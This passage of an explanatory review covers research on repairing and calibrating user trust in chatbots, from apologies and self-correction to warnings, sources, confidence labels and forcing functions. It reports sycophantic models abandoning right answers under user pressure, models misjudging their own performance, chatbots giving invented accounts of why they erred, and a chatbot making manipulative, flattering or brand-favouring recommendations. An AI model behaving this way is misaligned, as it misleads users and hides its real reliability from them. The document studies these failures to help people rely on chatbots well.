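where *a* and *b* are constants. Each doubling of *n* adds the same amount of trust, so going from 8 right answers to 16 helps no more than going from one to two. Participants saw 17 right answers after the error, and some still distrusted the model. The researchers warn that early errors may do irrevocable damage, but 17 answers can't show whether the damage would have lasted.

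The experiment also can't show that any of the remedies worked, because every participant got one and nothing in the results suggests that people without one would have recovered less. Participants may simply have noticed that the answers were right again. The Beta model also predicts a recovery that slows down, even without any repair. With only about 23 people per remedy, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences between the remedies.

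*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) included a comparison group that got no apology. The study showed 64 civilians videos of house searches in which a drone advised the searcher. Halfway through, the drone gave the all-clear just before the searcher met a thief or a smoking bomb. For half of the participants, it then apologised and blamed a faulty sensor. Trust recovered by 0.34 points on a six-point scale even without an apology, but by 0.80 points with one.

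Participants gave these ratings before they knew whether the drone's next piece of advice was right, so the apology raised their trust without any evidence that the drone had improved. A second study, with 65 soldiers, found no significant effect of apologising. Some of the soldiers later explained that it is normal in the army to say "I was wrong" but unusual to say "I am sorry".

People's beliefs about a machine's mind may also matter. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 400 people checked boxes that a robot fetched in a virtual warehouse. The robot made no mistakes for 80 of them. For the rest, it fetched the wrong box three times out of ten and, depending on the group, apologised each time, denied the mistake, promised to do better or said nothing.

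Apologies worked better for people who had said beforehand that the robot was capable of feelings. For each extra point on the scale of perceived feelings, the change in trust after a mistake was 0.44 points more favourable if the robot apologised and 0.32 if it denied the mistake. Perceived feelings and the change in trust were not significantly linked when the robot made a promise or said nothing. Only the link for apologies was significantly stronger than the link for silence. Esterwood and Robert didn't assign these beliefs at random, so people who credit robots with feelings may differ in other ways. If the same is true of companion chatbots, the users who see them as most human may also be the ones whose trust is easiest to regain.

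*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which apologies, explanations and promises lost their effect as a robot's errors mounted. In that research, a robot also lost more trust by breaking a promise than by making a simpler attempt to repair trust. But in the warehouse, apologies and denials kept working after repeated errors for people who thought the robot had feelings. Timing may also matter. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which more people followed a robot in a simulated emergency if it tried to repair their trust during the emergency than if it had done so after its earlier mistake.

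### AI doctors and friendly chatbots

Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil. On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 after the AI gave advice that conflicted with what participants already knew. Trust rose to 3.88 after an attempt to repair it, recovering about a third of the loss.

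The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of eight versions of the repair, each a different combination of three choices. The last column below gives the share of the variation in trust that each choice explained.

| Choice | Average trust after the repair | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| AI blamed itself / blamed the user for giving too little information | 3.99 / 3.77 | 0.8% |
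| AI offered comfort / offered information | 3.98 / 3.77 | 0.8% |
| Human-like doctor / plain ChatGPT window | 4.03 / 3.72 | 1.6% |

These effects were tiny, and some depended on each other. In the plain window, blaming the user led to clearly lower trust than accepting the blame (3.49 versus 3.96), but with the human-like doctor it made almost no difference. Every version included some repair, so Chen and colleagues can't show how much trust would have returned without it.

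Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) studied behavior as well as ratings in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*. In each of seven rounds, 132 students in Shanghai decided how many of 100 virtual coins to invest on a chatbot's advice. A person following a script played the chatbot, addressing the students as either a friend or a servant would. The chatbot's advice lost them coins in the fourth and sixth rounds.

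After the first loss, trust ratings fell by 1.53 points out of 10 for the friend chatbot and by 2.58 for the servant chatbot. The chatbot's role explained about 4% of the variation in this drop. It didn't significantly affect how far investments fell, or how quickly ratings or investments recovered. The abstract says that the friendly chatbot helped repair trust, but the paper's tests show only that its ratings fell less in the first place.

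The first loss also lowered trust ratings much more than investments. Across both groups, average trust fell from 8.23 to 6.18, while the next investment fell only from 76 coins to 71. An apology or explanation that improves trust ratings may therefore do little to change how much people rely on a chatbot.

### What chatbots do when users correct them

A person who apologises for a mistake can remember it and try to avoid it. A chatbot can use a correction that is still in the conversation, and some chatbots save notes for later conversations, but the correction doesn't immediately retrain the underlying model. A chatbot's promise to do better may therefore have no effect on what it does later.

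*I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), a thesis from Radboud University, examines real conversations in which users noticed errors. Users challenged false claims, asked questions they already knew the answer to, asked why the error had happened, or complained. The chatbots tended to mirror the user's view of the error without any understanding or memory behind it, which the thesis calls "performative accountability". A chatbot may confess when asked why it lied, or describe being confused when asked what confused it, but neither answer is good evidence of what went wrong.

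Chatbots can also be poor judges of their own performance. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, describes a 2025 study in which people and language models tried to identify 20 sketches. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10, identified 0.93 on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4. Another model, ChatGPT-4, identified 12.5. People were overconfident too, but they adjusted their estimates after the task. The models in this study are now old.

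A chatbot can also give in to a user and apologise for a correct answer. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models with extended reasoning switched off. After each model answered a question, a scripted user pushed a particular answer in three further messages.

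| What the user pushed | How often the model ended up agreeing |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a plain factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that one clue could rule out | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that took several clues to rule out | 29.7% |
| A personal choice with no right answer | 77.0% |

The models gave in mostly when they couldn't work out the answer. On the harder puzzles, they adopted the wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they usually failed, but in only 3.5% of those about puzzles they usually solved. Suppose that a model can solve half of the puzzles a user brings to it. If it gives in to a wrong answer, the chance that it couldn't solve the puzzle is

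0.355 / (0.355 + 0.035) ≈ 91%

If it holds firm, the chance is still about 40%. Giving in is therefore a strong sign that the model didn't know the answer, but it doesn't show that the user was right. Longer reasoning helped a great deal. The two models that Yang and colleagues retested with maximum reasoning never gave in on the harder puzzles.

Users often object without suggesting another answer. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers. There seems to be no good count of how often chatbots apologise and then repeat an error. However, *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges turned right answers into wrong ones, while neither challenging models nor asking them again fixed wrong answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that a challenge can lead a model to correct itself if it has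 enough room to reason before answering. An apology followed immediately by a new answer is therefore a poor reason to believe that answer.

### When a successful repair misleads the user

An apology or explanation that restores trust without making the chatbot more reliable can make the user's expectations less accurate. Imagine two chatbots, one that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time. Each chatbot's user at first expects it to be right 90% of the time, lowers this to 70% after seeing a mistake, and raises it to 80% after an apology. The apology makes the first user's expectation more accurate, but the second user's goes from 10 points too high to 20 points too high.

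| | Reliable chatbot | Unreliable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 95% | 60% |
| User's estimate after the mistake | 25 points too low | 10 points too high |
| User's estimate after the apology | 15 points too low | 20 points too high |

The same apology brings one user closer to the truth and takes the other further from it. It also gives neither of them any way to tell which chatbot they have. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a chatbot is reliable change like this:

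odds after the apology = odds before × P(apology if reliable) / P(apology if unreliable)

A response should raise trust only if a reliable chatbot is more likely to give it than an unreliable one. If both apologise 95% of the time when a user objects, an apology doesn't change the odds that the chatbot is reliable.

The warehouse robot got 70% of its boxes right whether it apologised, made promises or denied its mistakes, so any trust it regained through its words did not reflect better performance. Esterwood and Robert warn that effective trust repair could lead people to trust a robot that can't do the job. They also point out that designers could make apologies more effective by encouraging people to believe that robots have feelings, which some scholars consider deceptive.

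Developers can improve a chatbot's apologies without improving its answers. In *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, Hill, Owen and Hough (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, "I don't think that is right. Please try again," whether or not its answer contained an error. Instructions on how to recover from errors raised its average score from 49% to 77%. This is weak evidence that the instructions would help users, because AI models did the scoring, no users took part, and the study compared only four conversations with the instructions and four without. The scoring also gave credit for identifying the error and reassuring the user, so a model could score highly for a gracious apology even when its original answer had been right.

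### The case for repairing trust

Losing trust can also be a mistake, as it was for the people who gave up on Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting model. Kox and colleagues argue that one error doesn't make a machine useless, provided people understand what it can and can't do. If a programmer has abandoned a good coding assistant after one bad function, an apology that persuades them to try it again brings their trust closer to the assistant's actual reliability.

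A specific explanation can be more useful than an apology. A lawyer who is told that a chatbot can't search a court's records has a reason to check every citation, but not to stop using it for other work. The explanation has to be true, though, and a chatbot's own account of its error may not be, so a company that has investigated the fault is a better source.

Actual improvement in the machine also helps restore trust. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) cites research in which showing people that a robot had improved raised their trust in it above its original level. This higher trust is good if the improvement is real.

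Their own experiment tested whether it matters who corrects a chatbot. They had 120 people chat with Drew, a sociable chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. But people trusted Drew more if it had corrected itself, rating it 5.59 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 after Dr. Kerry's correction and 4.76 after the web page's.

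Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction protected Drew's credibility. But they asked about trust only at the end and had no group in which the error went uncorrected, so they can't show how much trust each correction gained or lost.

A chatbot that finds its own mistake gives better evidence of reliability than one that apologises after someone else has found it, so some extra trust may be justified. But the researchers had planned both Drew's error and its correction. People could place the same trust in a real chatbot that retracts right answers as readily as wrong ones, and that trust would not be justified.

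## What helps users adjust how much they rely on a chatbot?

An apology can raise trust in a chatbot whether the chatbot is good or bad. A remedy for overreliance has to lead people to reject wrong answers without also making them reject many right ones.

### How to judge a remedy

Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The user accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. If accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one both count as sound decisions, the user makes 76 + 4 = 80 of them. Here is what two imaginary remedies might do:

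| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Sound decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 76 | 16 | 80 |
| Remedy A | 72 | 6 | 86 |
| Remedy B | 57 | 12 | 65 |

Remedy B makes the user accept a quarter fewer answers, both right and wrong. An experiment that used only wrong answers would show a 25% drop in overreliance but would not measure the 19 right answers that the user now rejects.

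The count gives both mistakes equal weight, though one is often more serious than the other. Remedy B stops the user from accepting 4 wrong answers but also makes them reject 19 right ones, so it is worth using only if accepting a wrong answer does at least 4.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of drug doses, where rejecting a right answer may just mean asking a pharmacist.

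The chatbot's accuracy matters too. Suppose a share *p* of its answers are wrong, and a remedy lowers acceptance of wrong answers by *w* and of right answers by *r*. If both mistakes are equally costly, the remedy helps when

*p* × *w* > (1 − *p*) × *r*

Remedy A lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 30% (*w* = 0.50) and of right answers from 95% to 90% (*r* = 0.05), so it helps only if the chatbot is wrong more than about 9% of the time. A remedy that worked well with an old chatbot could therefore do harm with a more accurate one, if people respond to the remedy in the same way. Many experiments use a chatbot that is wrong half the time, which makes any remedy that increases suspicion look more helpful than it would be with a more accurate chatbot.

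In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three remedies in a similar way. They asked 400 Americans to answer two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate, from photographs, the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. Participants answered, read advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left out, so they had to work out what it implied.

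The researchers looked only at cases where people had first disagreed with the advice, and divided the share of good advice they followed by the share of bad advice they followed. A similar ratio for the imaginary user is 95% / 80% ≈ 1.2 without a remedy, 3.0 with remedy A, and still 1.2 with remedy B. On the logic questions, all three real remedies made people follow less bad advice, but only the reminder significantly improved the ratio. None improved it for the jars.

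A better ratio doesn't guarantee better decisions. Someone who accepted 40 of the 80 right answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones would score 2.0 but make only 55 sound decisions out of 100.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and an explanation might expose a mistake. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants had help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose answers the researchers had prepared with real AI tools. Theta was wrong on half the questions, and participants never learned which ones. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

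| What came with the answer | People who agreed when Theta was right | People who agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as a good remedy should. (Wrong answers did so well in the top row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

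Whether sources or explanations help more depends on how often the chatbot is right. People using Theta made sound decisions 53% of the time with only sources and 48% with only explanations. If they had agreed at the same rates with a chatbot that was right 80% of the time, the figures would have been 65% with sources, 66% with explanations and 69% with both. Explanations can improve people's decisions overall just by making them trust a mostly accurate chatbot more, even if they become worse at catching its errors.

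Theta sometimes contradicted itself when explaining a wrong answer, which gave people a way to notice the error. In one explanation, it claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. When the explanation for a wrong answer contained a contradiction, 69.7% of people agreed with the answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, which had arisen by chance, so the particular questions may account for some of the difference.

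Most people still accepted the contradictory answers. People in Park and colleagues' experiment caught most contradictions, but the researchers had asked them to look for errors. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight their own inconsistencies, but this has not been tested. Highlighting inconsistencies would not help with false explanations that are internally consistent, as nine of Theta's twelve were.

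People seldom open the sources a chatbot links to. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They still usually answered wrong, even though the sources were real and relevant. Real chatbots sometimes link to pages that don't exist or don't support the claim.

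*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews research on chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients and others. It uses this experiment to distinguish features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it look more authoritative. A link to a source can do both. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although fewer of them agreed with Theta.

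The effort of checking may also explain why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This favours short excerpts over bare links. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser et al., 2026), most of the eight participants liked having sources, but one said they probably wouldn't click on them when in a rush. Participants preferred designs that showed the relevant passage beside the claim.

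### A button for checking

A chatbot can also offer to check an answer for the user. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 adults who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and got false advice, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was either very conversational or less so. Some participants had no way to check the answer. Others saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button for checking it, or a button they had to press before they could continue.

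People found the false advice more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a conversational style weakening people's usual sense that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of the people who had the optional button used it. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and the warning icon alone did not lower it.

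This rate of checking is much higher than Kim and colleagues found, perhaps because the question concerned health or because pressing one button is easier than reading three websites. But participants saw only one answer each, so the experiment can't show whether they would use the button less over time. All the answers were false, so it also can't show how the tool would affect people's trust in true ones. A check that reliably confirms true answers should reduce trust in false answers without reducing trust in true ones, which a general warning can't do. But if the check makes mistakes, it could confirm a false answer and increase people's trust in it.

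### Warnings, general and specific

Warnings are easy to add, but their effects vary widely. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. Students who read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check them. The warning about maths had no significant effect, and few students checked the maths problems.

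Some students told the researchers that they had already trusted AI's mathematical abilities before the study. Some said that the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines, had kept them from checking. The warning had not changed students' trust in AI and did nothing to reduce the time needed for checking, so both remained obstacles. A specific warning also has to be updated when the model changes, because telling people to distrust something that a new version does well would have the same effect as remedy B.

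Studies disagree about whether general warnings help. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025) reports an experiment with 208 Korean adults in which a warning about hallucinations reduced acceptance of false statements from AI. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) studied 1,223 people and found that a warning in advance lowered their trust in AI-generated information but didn't reduce the influence of a misleading article on their reasoning. A simple disclaimer had no effect, but correcting the specific claims afterwards did help. The review of organisations' chatbots found that warnings had weak and mixed effects, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say*.

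A warning may work better if it appears only when something seems to be wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser tool that monitored conversations for manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a particular brand. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes made manipulative recommendations. Participants followed 71.7% of these recommendations without the tool and 53.7% when it warned them at the moment of manipulation. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed the recommendations.

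The warnings made people resist manipulative recommendations more, but didn't make them better at recognising manipulation. People could report manipulative messages, but 80% never did, and the warnings didn't significantly change how aware of manipulation they said they had been. The result covers only manipulative recommendations, so it is unclear whether the warnings also put people off good ones. Software may also detect manipulation more easily than false statements, which can look exactly like true ones.

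Targeted warnings run into another problem as chatbots improve. Imagine a detector that flags 80% of wrong answers but also flags 10% of right ones:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged per 1,000 | Right answers flagged per 1,000 | Share of warnings that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 93% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but its warnings are mistaken more often when the chatbot is better. Users who learn this will start to ignore the warnings, which Bo and colleagues call alarm fatigue. They suggest adding disclaimers only where errors are particularly common.

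### When the chatbot states its confidence

A chatbot could help users decide what to check by stating how confident it is in each answer. Its stated confidence would have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and says "80% confident" every time, it describes its average accuracy correctly but doesn't help the user find the errors.

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, maths or medicine. Some answers came with a high or low confidence level, shown as a label or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others came with sources alone, with sources and cautious or confident wording, or with no indicator. The indicators had small effects on people's ratings of the answer and the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

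The researchers chose the confidence levels and could show high confidence for a wrong answer, so the experiment shows how people react to a confidence rating, but not whether a model's real confidence would help them. It also measured people's opinions rather than how much they relied on the model.

Users may not agree on what the rating means. In the interviews, some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". An overconfident chatbot would discourage a user who thinks this way from checking answers when checking is most useful.

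Bo and colleagues tested highlighting based on the probability that a language model itself gives each possible next word. They coloured a word red if GPT-4o had given it less than about a 37% chance, and pink if the chance was between about 37% and 61%. These probabilities measure how predictable a word was, so a low one may mean only that the model could have phrased a true sentence in several ways. Highlighting affected people's reliance less than the other two remedies did, and it lowered their opinion of the advice.

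A chatbot might convey uncertainty more clearly in plain words. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park had a chatbot begin some of its answers with "I'm not sure". People checked the source for 70% of those answers, compared with 30% of the others. With the phrase, they accepted 50% of answers that had an irrelevant source, down from 60%, and 57% of answers that had a relevant one, down from 63%. This was a pilot study with six participants, and the researchers chose which answers would sound unsure, so the phrase didn't reflect the chatbot's actual uncertainty.

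A model's confidence can be wrong as well as hard to read. The older sketch-identifying models that Bittel described were badly overconfident. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that checking whether a model's confidence matches the quality of its output is often not enough, because the danger depends on how people respond. A convincing test would show people a current model's own confidence in each answer and count how many right and wrong answers they accept. None of these experiments did that with a confidence rating that people could easily understand.

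### Making people think first

Designers can also add a step, called a cognitive forcing function, that makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking. The best-known version has people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing steps reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. People disliked the versions that worked best, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

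Answering first doesn't seem to offer much protection against a chatbot that gives arguments for its answers. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered the questions and rated their confidence before talking to the advisor, yet it still persuaded most of the unsure students who got no feedback. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, where everyone also answered first, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% after reading GPT-4o's advice. They would have got 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and GPT-4o's. Nobody in these studies saw the advice without answering first, so people might have done even worse that way.

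Forcing steps may also help least where people need them most. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 373-person experiment on psychiatric risk assessment in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In their own experiment, participants who had to write a response to each warning followed 63.0% of the manipulative recommendations, which was not significantly different from the rates for participants who saw simple warnings or none.

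Leaving out the chatbot's final answer is another way to make people think. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, this helped people stick with their own answer when the advice was bad, but reading the advice took them significantly longer. By one measure, it also made them ignore more good advice about the jars. Some may have decided that working out the chatbot's estimate wasn't worth the effort.

The content of the interruption matters too. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people do writing tasks with an AI tool that first presented a plan. Before judging the resulting draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Combining the two exercises brought no clear benefit and may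 have done harm.

However, participants thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two exercises by asking its users would have picked the less effective one.

### Changing how the chatbot behaves

Making a chatbot less friendly is one of the few changes to its behaviour that researchers have tested. People found false health advice less credible when it came from Liao and Sundar's less conversational assistant. But the warm chatbot that Yazan and colleagues tested may have made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. If so, a cooler tone would make people reject more answers without making them better at choosing which to reject.

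There may also be a limit to how far designers can reduce a chatbot's apparent warmth. Yazan and colleagues' participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth 4.78 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

Chatbots could admit their errors without being asked, as Drew did in Sen and Lee's experiment. Spearing and colleagues' results suggest that a specific correction can undo some of the influence of a false claim. In both cases, though, the researchers knew what was false and wrote the correction. A real chatbot would have to find the error first, and if it could do so immediately, it would do better to fix the answer before showing it. Volunteered corrections would therefore be most useful for errors discovered later. A company that found a fault could notify everyone who had received the bad answer, but no experiment seems to have tested such notices with chatbot users.

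Nobody seems to have tested reminders of past failures either. Before drafting a legal argument, for instance, a chatbot could mention that it invented a case the last time the user asked for one. This would help people who forget earlier errors or don't connect them with the task at hand. But the chatbot would need a record of its failures, which could include only those that someone had noticed and reported.

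A chatbot could also recommend a particular check, such as looking up a case in a court's database. In their experiment, Bo and colleagues gave people a vaguer reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, and it still helped with the logic questions. A specific recommendation should help more because people wouldn't have to decide how to check, but this is untested.

Chatbots might eventually time such prompts according to what the user is doing. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring how long people look at an answer and how quickly they accept it, and they plan to collect more data to build a model that detects overreliance from behaviour. Even a good model would have trouble distinguishing careless users from knowledgeable ones, since someone who knows the subject can also accept a right answer quickly.

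### Which remedy fits which cause

A well-designed remedy can still fail if it addresses the wrong cause. For example, a lawyer who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases needs to be told, but a lawyer who knows this and has no time to check the cases needs a faster way to check them.

| Why the user doesn't adjust | Remedy that might help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Never finds out which answers are wrong | Feedback, or an easy way to check | Helped in short experiments |
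| Could check, but doesn't think of it | A prompt at the right moment | Helped against manipulation |
| Misjudges what the chatbot does well | A warning about a specific task | Worked for summaries, failed for maths |
| Forgets earlier failures | A reminder before similar tasks | Untested |
| Keeps prompting after repeated failures | The odds that the next attempt will work | Untested |
| Feels attached to the chatbot | A less warm tone | Untested on attached users |

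Someone who accepts unchecked answers because errors would cost little may not need a remedy at all.

Feedback has the strongest support, because it helped in Jones and colleagues' experiments and, combined with payment, in Shaw and Nave's. Outside the laboratory, users could get some feedback by checking a few answers at random. The choice has to be random because people who check only what sounds wrong will keep missing plausible errors.

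But a small sample can be falsely reassuring. If a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong and the errors are independent, someone who checks 20 answers has a 36% chance of finding no errors. At a 14% error rate, the chance is still about 5%. Twenty correct answers in a row can therefore rule out a very high error rate but not a moderate one. Users would also need a separate sample for each kind of task. It is also unclear whether people who made random checks would change how much they rely on a chatbot.

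Teaching people about AI might also help. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in people's self-reported familiarity with AI terms went with about 50% higher odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong. People who reported more familiarity did not do significantly worse when the chatbot was right. A good remedy should produce this pattern. But people who already know about AI may differ in other ways from people who have just taken a course on it, so a course may not have the same effect.

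### Who pays for the extra effort

Checking takes time, and the user usually supplies it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question if they clicked on a source and 1.08 if they had sources but didn't click. Their accuracy was 12.8 percentage points higher when Theta was wrong and 6.9 points higher when it was right. If clicking caused these differences, then with a chatbot that is right 80% of the time it would add

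0.2 × 12.8 + 0.8 × 6.9 ≈ 8 percentage points

for about one extra minute per question. That comes to roughly 13 minutes for each additional right answer, which is a bargain for a question about medication and a poor use of time for most trivia.

It makes sense, then, to save interruptions for questions where errors do real damage, and users seem to want something like this. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for roleplay, entertainment or games. But a chatbot can't always detect how much is at stake, because a question about fish oil might come from a curious reader or from someone about to have surgery.

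The people who bear the burden of a check aren't always the ones it protects. A court can put that burden on a careless lawyer, as Alabama's did, but a chatbot company has less incentive to put it on customers, who might move to a competitor with fewer interruptions. Employers may be better placed to require checks, because they bear some of the cost of both the errors and the time spent checking. They would have to allow for that time in their deadlines, or staff would face the same pressure as the Boston University students.

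### Whether the effects last

Most of these experiments were very short. The typical participant took about 15 minutes in Kim and colleagues' study and under 10 in Bo and colleagues', and Liao and Sundar's participants saw only one answer. A button that nearly half of people press on the first day might go unused after a month.

Research on computer security gives some reason to expect that users will overlook warnings about a chatbot's answers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite findings that people get used to repeated warnings and stop noticing them, though changing a warning's appearance slows the decline. People also disregard warnings more often when the warnings interrupt another task. A warning about a chatbot's answer will often do this, but delaying it might let the user act on the answer first.

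A remedy could also work while it is present without teaching people anything. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake and discussed their judgements with an AI system. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% during the sessions with AI, but by the fourth week their accuracy when judging new items alone had fallen by 15.3%.

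The AI in that study helped people judge the news, so the result may not carry over to tools that help people judge a chatbot. But a user who depends on a detector to flag bad answers could easily lose the habit of looking for them, and would then be poorly prepared for a chatbot without a detector. Researchers could test this by giving people a detector for several weeks, taking it away, and counting how many right and wrong answers they then accept.
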